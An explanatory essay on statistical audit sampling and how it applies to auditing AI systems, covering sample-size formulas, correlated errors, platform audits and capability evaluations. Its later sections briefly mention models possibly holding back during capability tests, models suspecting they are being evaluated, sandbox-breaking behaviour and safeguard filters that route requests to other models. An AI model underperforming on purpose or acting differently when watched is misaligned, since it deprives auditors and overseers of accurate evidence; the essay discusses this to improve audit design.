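# Sampling for AI system audits: how to choose the model versions, training data and decisions to test

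## What audit sampling is and how it reaches a conclusion

In an audit, someone outside the work checks whether a thing is as the people responsible for it describe it. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which an accountant tests a company's accounts against invoices, contracts and bank records. Audits of AI systems are newer and test claims about how a developer trained a system, what the system can do and how it behaves in use. In both kinds, there is far more to examine than anyone has time for, so the auditor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Audit sampling is the set of methods for choosing that part and working out how strong a conclusion it supports.

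Most of these methods come to AI from accounting. The main international text is International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues and national regulators adopt. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the version issued by the Irish regulator IAASA, defines sampling as applying audit procedures to less than 100% of a population, such that every item has a chance of selection and the auditor gains a reasonable basis for conclusions about the whole population. The text is stable, and IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would rewrite three related standards but not ISA 530.

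The American standard for audits of listed companies, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, weighs the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong conclusion would do. If that comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything. This can be sensible when a handful of large investments makes up an entire balance, but such cases are the exception. The UK regulator's 2023 review of seven large audit firms, FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, found that sampling was still prevalent despite heavy investment in data analytics. One firm envisaged sampling becoming a last resort, but even the firms moving that way expected to keep sampling wherever a client's data was too poor to analyse in full.

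### The basic terms

ISA 530 defines the population as the entire set of data from which the auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wishes to draw conclusions. The definition treats these as one set, but the data the auditor wants to know about can differ from the list the auditor draws from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. ISA 530 does not use that term, but it requires evidence that the population from which the auditor draws is complete. The PCAOB explains that completeness matters because an auditor who samples recorded sales will never find an unrecorded one, however large the sample. To find it, the auditor has to start from another source that would include it, such as the shipping documents, and work back to the ledger.

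A sampling unit is one of the items that make up the population, such as a cheque, an invoice or a customer's balance. In an AI audit there are three main candidates. A model version is one identifiable set of trained weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), released or not. A data batch is a set of training material with a common source, purpose or training stage. An operational decision is one output or completed run of the system in real use that affects someone or something. A developer may have a few dozen versions, while its customers have millions of decisions. An auditor learns about a version mostly by running it and about a batch mostly by reading it. A decision has already happened, so the auditor learns about it from records.

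A stratum is a part of the population that the auditor samples separately because it may behave differently. Dividing the population this way can reduce the sample size needed, because items within a stratum resemble each other. Under ISA 530, the auditor can project results from a stratum only to the items in that stratum. The US government's audit office (GAO) applies similar reasoning to organisations with several sites. Under GAO (2026), an auditor can treat all the sites as one population if their controls belong to a single overall system. If local managers can make significant changes to the controls, that is a reason to treat the sites as separate populations, each with its own sample and conclusion.

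Random selection means choosing items by chance, with known probabilities, for example with a random number generator. Systematic selection, such as taking every fiftieth item after a random start, comes close to this if the list has no pattern that repeats at the same interval. In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without any system and tries to avoid bias. Nobody can calculate the probability of selecting an item this way, so ISA 530 rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling. In practice, people confuse the two. The FRC reviewed audit files in which the team had recorded its method as random but had picked items haphazardly, and in some instances this meant the projection of errors to the population could be inaccurate.

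Targeted selection means choosing items because they look risky, such as the largest payments, the entries on an exception report, or the transactions just before year-end. It works well for finding failures but poorly for estimating how common they are. *Audit Sampling* (Ang, 2013) gives the example of an auditor who tests every sale above S$10,000. That auditor learns nothing about the rest of the sales, and GAO calls it incorrect to project such results to the untested part. Targeted selection also combines well with random sampling. An auditor can test all the inventory items worth more than $10 million, draw a random sample from the remainder, and combine the two results into a conclusion about the whole inventory.

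Sampling risk is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the same procedure would have given on the entire population. The auditor may find a problem where there is none, which usually causes extra work before the mistake is discovered. The auditor may also miss a real problem, and that mistake tends to end up in the published opinion. Non-sampling risk covers every other way of reaching a wrong conclusion, such as using a procedure that cannot detect the problem or failing to recognise an error in an examined item. A larger sample reduces sampling risk but not non-sampling risk, which remains even if the auditor examines every item. Both contribute to detection risk, the risk that the audit misses a failure that matters to its conclusion.

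### Attribute sampling, step by step

Auditors use attribute sampling for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an authorised person approved an invoice or whether a transaction carries the right rate of tax. It produces a failure rate but does not directly measure sums of money.

The auditor begins by defining a failure, which auditing standards call a deviation. For payments, GAO's example is "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual." The definition must include all the conditions relevant to the purpose of the test, and only those. Suppose the auditor asks customers to confirm what they owe, and one customer's payment was in the post on the confirmation date. The customer's records and the company's will differ, but under ISA 530 this is not a misstatement, and counting it as one would distort the result.

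The auditor then uses judgement to set a tolerable rate and a confidence level. The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate the auditor will accept without changing the planned conclusion. PCAOB suggests 5% or less where the auditor plans to rely heavily on a control and has no other tests of it, and 10% or more where the auditor relies on it less or has other evidence. The confidence level is how sure the auditor wants to be that the true rate does not exceed the tolerable one. GAO generally uses 90% for tests of controls because its auditors also learn about controls in other ways. For tests of legal compliance, it suggests 80% where the related controls work and 95% where they do not.

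Then the auditor draws the items at random and applies the same test to each. If a sampled cheque was properly voided, the auditor replaces it with another. If the documents behind an item are missing and no other procedure is suitable, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count the item as a failure. Without this rule, an organisation could improve its result by losing documents.

The auditor then counts the failures. At a tolerable rate of 5% and 90% confidence, GAO's table allows no failures in a sample of 45, one in 78, two in 105, three in 132 and four in 158. An auditor who expects no failures tests 45 items because that is the smallest sample, and accepts that a single failure means the test is failed. The auditor may not then add a few items and apply the same table to the larger sample, because retesting populations whenever they fail lets them pass more often than the stated confidence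 allows.

To reach a conclusion, the auditor compares the number of deviations in the sample with the tolerable rate. In the PCAOB's worked example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, so the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low. With two or more deviations, that risk may be unacceptably high. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would still contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Whatever the count, the auditor also has to investigate the nature and cause of each deviation. If several share a feature, such as location or month, that may justify examining every item with that feature.

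### The zero-failure formula

The figure of 45 comes from a short piece of probability. Let p be the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out, written as a fraction, and c the confidence level. If the true rate is p, a randomly drawn item is clean with probability 1 − p. Two in a row are clean with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a run of clean items that would be unlikely if the population were that bad, with a probability no greater than 1 − c:

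(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − c). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Any true rate above p makes a clean run less likely still, so the same n covers those rates as well. Quality engineers use this result under the name of the success run theorem, and Jose (2023) states it with reliability, which is 1 − p, in place of the failure rate. Rounded up to whole items, it gives these sample sizes:

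| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

GAO's table for compliance tests has 58 where the formula has 59, a trivial difference because 58 clean items give 94.9% confidence. At 95% confidence, the sample size can be approximated by dividing three by the failure rate, which gives 60 items for a 5% rate, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* uses this method to arrive at 300 clean tests for a failure rate below 1%.

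In the table, going from 90% to 99% confidence only doubles the sample, but each tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies it by about ten. Every item in the sample also has to pass. The documentation for the statistical software package *reliability* includes this warning with the figure of 2,995, stating that the test does not achieve the bound if there is any failure.

The formula can also be solved for the upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the sample. For n clean items at confidence c, it is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). The audit firms in the British review mostly plan for zero deviations, and FRC found that they test between 10 and 60 items for a control that operates many times a day. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is 3.8% for 60 clean items and about 21% for ten. The firms seldom test as few as ten, and when they do, they need only a little assurance from the test.

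The formula does not include population size because the chance of drawing a failure depends only on the proportion of failures. A sample of 59 clean items therefore provides as much evidence about ten million invoices as about ten thousand. ISA 530 accordingly describes the effect of population size as negligible for large populations. In a small population, the sample takes up a significant share of the list, so the auditor needs somewhat fewer items. If a list of 200 items contains ten failures, for example, 51 clean draws provide as much evidence as 59 from a large population.

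Strictly, "95% confident" here means that a population with a failure rate of 5% or more would produce a clean sample of 59 less than 5% of the time. FRC reports that auditors read it as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated. The two readings are close for an auditor who began with no view about the failure rate, but one who had good reason to expect a high failure rate should be less reassured by the same 59 items.

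The derivation takes five things for granted. For a ledger of paid invoices they hold well enough; for AI systems they often do not.

1. The population is fixed. There is one failure rate p, and it belongs to the same set of items before, during and after the test. PCAOB would ideally have auditors use a method that can select from the entire period under audit, so that the sample and the conclusion cover the same stretch of time.
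2. The list is complete. An item missing from the sampling frame has no chance of selection, and the calculation treats it as if it did not exist.
3. The items are independent. Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is legitimate only if the result on one item leaves the chances for the next unchanged. This is why ISA 530 discourages taking a block of neighbouring items, which tend to resemble each other: fifty entries from one afternoon may amount to little more than one observation.
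4. Each item gets one clear verdict, pass or fail, and the verdict is right. The formula has no term for an examiner who overlooks a failure, or for two examiners who disagree.
5. Items do not react to being chosen. The approval on an invoice is either there or missing before the auditor draws a number, and it stays that way when the auditor opens the file.

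## Why the usual sampling rules fit AI systems poorly

Financial auditors often test software, and one of their rules limits how much testing they need to do. An automated control is a check that a program performs without human involvement, such as refusing a sale when the customer has reached a credit limit. *International Standard on Auditing 330, The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks*, advises that the auditor may not need to test such a control more extensively, because of the "inherent consistency of IT processing". The auditor can expect the control to work the same way until someone changes the program or the tables and files it uses. After one satisfactory test, the auditor mainly has to check that nobody has changed the program without authorisation and that the company ran the authorised version. If the control has not changed and does not guard against a significant risk,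 the auditor may rely on the old result and retest only in every third audit.

The rule makes sense for conventional software. A program that blocks one over-limit sale will block the next for the same reason, so one test covers every sale of that kind. Auditors sample manual controls much more heavily because a clerk doing the same check by hand may skip it when busy.

### Variation between runs

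Language models usually don't respond consistently to the same request. They calculate probabilities for the next piece of text and draw from them, so a request can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test in which AI agents handle personal tasks among emails, calendars, receipts and out-of-date information. The researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three runs for fewer than half of the tasks. An auditor who ran each task once would have recorded passes on many tasks that the same system failed on other runs.

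ShellBench tasks are long, with many places to go wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same inconsistency in tasks that most people find easy. The researchers tried 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required success across repeated runs and related variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

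Repetition alone explains part of that fall. A system that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. The five best models solved every task family at least once, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. One successful test is good evidence of ability, but auditors who follow the automated-control rule also treat it as evidence of consistency.

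These percentages do not carry over to ordinary use because the benchmark is a targeted selection. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The results are good evidence that strong models can be inconsistent, but a poor guide to how often a customer would encounter this.

The rule also depends on knowing when the program has changed. In an AI system, a change to the instructions, tools or filters can matter as much as new weights. In ShellBench, the same model, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, scored 56% in one software environment, Pi, and 38.1% in another, Claude Code. A company that rents its model from a provider may not hear of a change. For changes the company does know about, ISA 330 has a sensible rule that if substantially different controls were used at different times in the period, the auditor considers each one separately.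 This is an occasional complication in accounting, but the auditor of a company that updates its AI system every month would have twelve versions to consider in a year.

### One system with many failure rates

The zero-failure formula uses a single failure rate, p, but an AI system's failure rate depends heavily on its task and input. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) illustrates this with an old study of GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a set of planning puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 produced valid first plans for 40 of 100 problems. When asked to judge plans, it rejected one of 55 valid plans and accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

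GPT-4, the judge, was therefore wrong on about 2% of valid plans and 84% of invalid ones, so its overall error rate depends on how many of the plans are valid. The same model would be wrong about 6% of the time if 95% of incoming plans were valid, and about 43% of the time if half were. An auditor who tested it on a month of mostly valid plans would get an accurate error rate for that month, but that rate would be very misleading for a month in which the planner produced many invalid plans.

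Differences between capabilities can be just as large. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. The 73% is a share of all errors, not a failure rate, so it depends partly on how many prompts involve pictures. Even so, an auditor who tested only typed questions would have missed most of the errors in this benchmark.

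Averaging across many benchmarks can also hide differences between tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A high place on the index does not guarantee acceptable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six newer models, including the top two on the index, tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

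In an earlier round of the same test, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work met 65% of the items on a grading list, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of it if a human had submitted it. The test was small, with six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch had also dropped a chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the average leaves out some of the work that models do best. On the remaining tasks, the models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that required judgement.

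The same unevenness appears within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed research tasks without help 79% of the time for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. These tasks look closely related to an outsider. Three hundred tests of monitoring without a failure would put its failure rate below 1%, but would set no limit on the failure rate for launching.

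### Correlated errors and the design effect

A clerk's misunderstanding affects only the invoices that clerk processes, but when a single model processes all the invoices, a misunderstanding affects every similar one. Failures therefore tend to bunch together. In ShellBench, the agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%, and failed to hide a confidential banking token in 18.6%. An auditor can learn a good deal from one case about other cases of the same task, but much less about cases of other tasks.

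Auditors can make this worse by the way they write tests. A common shortcut is to write a template, such as a customer's letter with gaps for the name, date and amount, and fill it in many times. Ten letters from one template may then all fail because the system misreads the wording they share. If the system handles that wording correctly, the tenth pass adds little evidence to the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect. Suppose the auditor writes m cases from each template. Score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and call the variance of a single score σ². Let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same template. At ρ = 0 they are no more alike than scores from different templates, and at ρ = 1 all the cases from a template pass or fail together. The variance of the total for one template has two parts. The m individual scores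 contribute mσ², and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different scores contribute ρσ² each:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the cases were independent, the variance would be just mσ². The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise estimate.

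Take 30 templates with ten cases each and a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 tests are worth about 55. If all 300 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 5.3%, where 300 independent tests would have given 1%. The correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation within a template (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound if all 300 tests are clean |
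|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

The bounds for 0.1 and 0.5 are approximations, because they put an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula, while the design effect is meant to describe the variance of an estimated rate. A more direct argument gives a similar answer for 0.5. If the system fails about half the cases from each faulty template, ten cases from one would almost certainly include a failure, so 300 clean tests make it very likely that none of the 30 templates is faulty. By the zero-failure formula, 30 clean templates limit the share of faulty templates in the wider population to 9.5%. Since the system fails only half the cases from those, the overall failure rate is at most about 4.8%. The true bound can be lower if failures are spread more evenly over the templates. All of these figures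 also assume that the 30 templates are a random sample of the situations the auditor cares about, which is seldom true of templates that someone made up.

The auditor cannot estimate ρ from a sample in which every case passes, because the scores do not vary. They must instead take a value from earlier tests in which the system sometimes failed, or assume the worst and count each template as one test. Writing more templates is better. The same 300 tests spread over 60 templates, with five cases each, have an effective size of 100 at a correlation of 0.5, and the bound falls to about 3%. Running one case repeatedly has the same weakness as filling in one template. It shows how consistent the system is on that case but gives little evidence about others.

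### Missing items, wrong verdicts and reactions to the test

An auditor can sample payments from a company's ledger, but there is no list of all the requests that people might send to an AI system. The auditor can take past requests from the logs, if the company kept them, or write new ones and risk leaving out what users really ask. Even a very large collection of real requests does not guarantee representative results. The ShellBench researchers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, but they did not test the models inside several popular consumer products. UA.News notes that the results may therefore not fully reflect what users of those products experience.

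Whether an item passes is also less certain than in accounting, where an invoice either has an approval or doesn't. An agent can finish a task and still do something unacceptable along the way. About 10% of the ShellBench attempts with a generally correct result broke at least one safety requirement. Whether those attempts count as failures depends on the claim under audit. The auditor has to decide this before testing starts, because otherwise they may adjust the definition of failure to fit the results.

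Examiners make mistakes as well, and an auditor with thousands of outputs to read may want to use another model as the examiner. As a judge, GPT-4 caught only seven of 45 invalid plans, or about 16%. Suppose an examiner with the same weakness passes all 59 outputs in a random sample. At 95% confidence, the sample rules out a rate of detected failures above 5%. But if the examiner notices only 16% of failures, a detected rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 32%. GPT-4 is several generations old and a current model may judge much better, but the auditor has to measure how well it does. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* notes that an estimate of reliability is only as good as the reference answers and inputs behind it.

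Finally, an invoice exists before the auditor asks for it, whereas a model version produces test outputs only in response to the auditor's inputs. Those inputs may differ from ordinary ones in ways the system can detect, such as tidy wording or an invented company name. The developer may also connect the auditor to a different configuration from the one customers use. Past operational decisions carry less of this risk because the system made them before anyone selected them for an audit.

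### The 25-item rule in European platform audits

These problems have already come up in audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo independent audits. Much of what the auditors examine is the output of automated systems that recommend, rank or remove content. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) compared the use of sampling in the platforms' first risk assessments of themselves and in their auditors' first reports.

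EY, which audited Facebook, Google's platforms and Apple's App Store, among others, had the clearest rule. It tested 25 items from a population of more than 250 occurrences, and 10% of a smaller population, with a minimum of five. If a sample of 25 contained an exception, EY tested at least 15 more items, for a total of at least 40. KPMG mostly drew random samples and made them larger for riskier controls. Deloitte combined statistical sampling with the auditor's judgement and mentioned mathematical models for the sample size without naming them. Readers can check EY's sample sizes against its rule, but Sekwenz and colleagues complain that the reports do not explain which attributes EY tested or which risks they relate to.

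For 25 clean items, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. For 40 items with one failure, the bound is the rate p at which a sample of 40 would contain no more than one failure 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ + 40p(1 − p)³⁹ = 0.05

The solution is again about 11.3%, so if the extra 15 items are all clean, the auditor gets the same bound that the first 25 would have given without the exception. On a platform that makes a million moderation decisions, either result is compatible with about 113,000 wrong ones.

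The rule is slightly weaker than that when its two stages are treated as one procedure. Suppose the auditor accepts a population if the first 25 items are clean, or if they contain one failure and the next 15 are clean. A population with a failure rate of 11.3% then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two ways to pass. With 95% confidence, the whole procedure rules out only failure rates of about 12.7% or higher. This is a mild case of the problem that led GAO to forbid auditors from adding a few items after a failure and reading the same table again.

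EY's sample sizes would suit an auditor who has other evidence and needs only moderate assurance from the sample. For a tolerable failure rate of 10% and a confidence level of 90%, an auditor needs 22 items if none fail, or 38 if one fails. Using a sample of 25 for either a thousand decisions or a billion is also sound, because population size barely affects the calculation at that scale. The rule is much weaker for small populations. If an auditor applied it to a developer's 30 model versions, the sample would be five. If all five were clean, as many as 12 of the 30 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

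A more serious problem is that AI systems change. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that the rule is of limited use in highly dynamic systems, because the attributes being tested may change and make the evaluation out of date. Suppose a platform ran five versions of its moderation system in the year, for equal lengths of time. A random sample of 25 decisions would contain about five from each version, and if all five are clean, the upper bound on that version's error rate is 45%. The 11.3% bound applies to the year as a whole, not to the version now in use, which is probably the one the regulator and the public care about most.

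Sekwenz and colleagues also describe how the list auditors sample from can shrink. Earlier research on Twitter, now X, found that about 2% of posts became unavailable each month during the first year and a half. A sample taken after moderation leaves out content the platform has removed, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether those removals were right. EU rules require a representative sample, but auditors cannot sample records that have been deleted.

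### Where random sampling still works

The mathematics of sampling still holds for AI systems. Suppose a company keeps a complete record of the decisions its system made last quarter, and an auditor draws 59 of them at random and judges each one correctly. If all 59 are clean, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more in that record with 95% confidence. This is true even if a single model made all the decisions and its mistakes repeat, because the calculation relies only on the randomness of the auditor's draw. Correlated errors can make the result misleading when the auditor draws cases in clusters, such as by template or day, but counts each case as a separate test, or when the auditor extends the result to decisions outside the record.

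This kind of sampling also works when a system's answers to the same input vary between runs. Each recorded decision happened once and was either acceptable or not. For future decisions, p can be the average failure rate over all the inputs the system will receive and all the answers it might give. One run per input is enough for a valid bound if the configuration stays the same and the auditor draws fresh inputs at random from the kind the system will meet in use. The variation rules out only the shortcut of testing an automated control once, so an AI system needs the larger random samples that auditors have long used for controls performed by people.

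Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on older work in software engineering to reach a similar position. Zhao argues that a claim that a model is reliable has to specify the users and the conditions of use, and that tests support the claim to the extent that they match those conditions. Even a benchmark can contribute evidence if its scope and sampling match the intended use, or if someone can justify the connection. Zhao also separates testing that looks for faults from testing that assesses reliability. Tests that represent normal use may find fewer unknown faults but still give better evidence of how the system will perform for its users. *Humanity's First Exam* looks for faults and EY's 25 items assess reliability, so an auditor would be wrong to read a failure rate from the exam or to rely on the 25 items to find rare faults.

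I find no good answer to this reply as far as it goes, but it is expensive to follow.

An auditor who wants to rule out a 5% failure rate for four capabilities in each of three versions has twelve populations to sample, and needs 59 items without a failure from each, or 708 in all. A single sample of 59 from all twelve combined would take far less testing, but it could miss a capability that hardly works. For example, if scanned documents make up a tenth of a system's inputs, and the system fails on half of them but on nothing else, its overall failure rate is only 5%.

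## Defining what to sample from, one capability at a time

Each capability needs its own population, made up of the model versions, data, inputs and decisions relevant to a claim about that capability. The auditor defines this population before sampling from it.

An invented example illustrates this here and in later sections. An insurer uses an AI assistant to handle claims on household policies. An insurance claim is called a "case" from here on, to avoid confusion with the claims that auditors test. For each case, the assistant extracts the facts from the customer's documents, recommends approval or denial, and writes a letter explaining the outcome. One decision is one case taken through all three tasks. Over the audit period of one calendar year, the insurer used five model versions in turn, V1 to V5. They made 400,000, 300,000, 60,000, 340,000 and 100,000 decisions, or 1.2 million in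 all.

### From a claim to a population

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. Name the capability that the claim is about.
3. List the versions, configurations, training data and decisions that bear on it.
4. Fix the audit period.
5. State what the population leaves out, and why.

"The assistant is accurate" is too vague to test, because no result would clearly contradict it. The auditor could instead test the claim that the assistant wrongly recommended denial in no more than 1% of the cases it decided this year. In its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST also asks evaluators to define clear objectives and select benchmarks that meet them. The draft was open for comment until March 2026, and researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy alone is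 not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective.

The word "wrongly" still needs a definition. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) borrows a framework from political science with four levels: a broad idea, an exact definition, a measuring procedure and the results. It traces several criticisms of AI evaluations to people skipping the definition. For the insurer, a wrongful denial might mean one that the policy wording does not support, or one that the insurer reversed on appeal. Reversals are easy to count, but the count leaves out every customer who never appealed, so even an accurate count could be the wrong measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general mistake as treating data collected for one purpose as evidence for a different claim.

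The claim also determines the denominator. Suppose the assistant recommends denial in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and 100 of those denials are wrong. Wrongful denials are then 1% of all cases but 10% of denials. An insurer would rather publish the lower figure, but the higher one is more useful to a customer who has just been denied.

This choice also affects the amount of work. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out wrongful denials in 1% of all cases at 95% confidence takes 299 randomly drawn cases with no wrongful denials. If the insurer's records reliably show that a tenth of all cases are denials, only about 30 of those 299 could contain a wrongful denial. The auditor can instead sample only from denials and rule out a failure rate of 10% among them, which supports the same claim with 29 clean cases.

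How narrowly to name the capability depends on what the evidence can support. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a medical example in which researchers showed that an AI system was good at detecting a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, measured against ophthalmologists' judgement. According to the paper, this is evidence for that specific task, and regulators should allow reliance only within the scope of the evidence. Similarly, a test on typed forms is weak evidence of how well the insurer's assistant reads photographs of damage. The auditor could therefore split "extracting facts" in two, but every split adds another population to sample. Splitting is worthwhile where the failure rates may differ and the insurer would act on the difference.

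For the claim about denials, the list at the third step contains all five versions, the decisions they made, and the training data most likely to have shaped the recommendations, such as past cases with the decisions that staff reached. Configurations are easier to overlook. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists parts such as the system's instructions, input and output filters, the rules that route requests between models, the databases the system can search, its tools and its memory. Proving that the list is complete is a separate task.

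The auditor has to specify the period's start and end dates and which event must fall between them, because a case may arrive in December and get its recommendation in January. Here, that event is the recommendation.

Auditors should state the exclusions as carefully as the rest of the definition, since readers will otherwise assume there are none. The insurer's population excludes cases staff handled without the assistant, cases customers withdrew early, and versions the insurer tried but never used on customers. If staff took over the hardest cases, the audit's error rate describes the easier ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A conclusion about V5 would then lapse when the insurer replaces V5 or gives it new instructions.

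### Live decisions and best attainable performance

An AI developer might claim, "No model we hold could find and exploit a serious flaw in widely used software without expert help." The same five steps lead to a very different population for this claim.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". The paper distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. The insurer's claim is about performance, specifically what the assistant recommended in real cases, and an auditor can settle it from the records of those cases. Because the developer's claim is about competence, records of ordinary use provide little evidence about it. Most users never ask for an attack, and filters may stop those who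 do.

The auditor therefore looks for the best performance anyone could get from the model, testing it with good tools, skilled instructions, many attempts and the safeguards off. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports one such test, in which Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities its models could rediscover. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. These figures don't measure how often customers' requests lead to such discoveries, but the auditor doesn't need that to test the claim. They cover only part of the claim, however, because rediscovering a known flaw is different from exploiting a new one.

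Several attempts matter because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The auditor also has to consider whether the model held back during the test, which can make it look less capable than it is. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model.

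An average over versions can't show that no version is able to carry out an attack. If a developer holds 30 versions and one can carry out the attack, the claim is false even if the other 29 are harmless. Brundage and colleagues list what a developer may hold besides its public product, including saved checkpoints, internal research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. Even an accurate audit of the flagship product can therefore mislead readers about the company as a whole.

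The strongest version may also be one that nobody outside the company can use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the evaluation group METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. One version may not be the strongest at everything, so the auditor has to identify the strongest version separately for each capability. Mythos 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 at finding vulnerabilities, but Anthropic deliberately limited its gains in some kinds of AI research, where Help Net Security reports that the two are roughly level.

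### One model, two systems

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. For the previous release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called Fable and Mythos "two configurations" of one model.

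An auditor who identified systems by their weights would list Fable and Mythos as one item and might test whichever was easier to get. That would be a serious mistake when auditing a claim about cyber ability. Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were released in June 2026. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* reports that Mythos 5 had high success rates in offensive hacking tests, while Fable 5's active safeguards suppressed such results almost completely.

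The product's name is not enough to identify a system either. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when it blocks a biology request, Opus 5 does. Hacking questions sent to Fable 5.2 would therefore partly measure the filter and partly an older model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards on the June release were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, so an auditor who tested ordinary requests might never see the switch. The filters also change between releases. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1.

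The right configuration to test depends on the claim. Mythos is appropriate for claims about what an attacker could do with stolen weights, since the attacker would not have to use the filters. Fable is appropriate for claims about what an ordinary user can get, or about how often the safeguards block a harmless question, which can't be measured on Mythos.

### When units can share a sample

Business Standard reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly in general coding and knowledge work. An auditor testing a claim about coding might reasonably put the two in one population and halve the testing, though such grouping may not always be safe.

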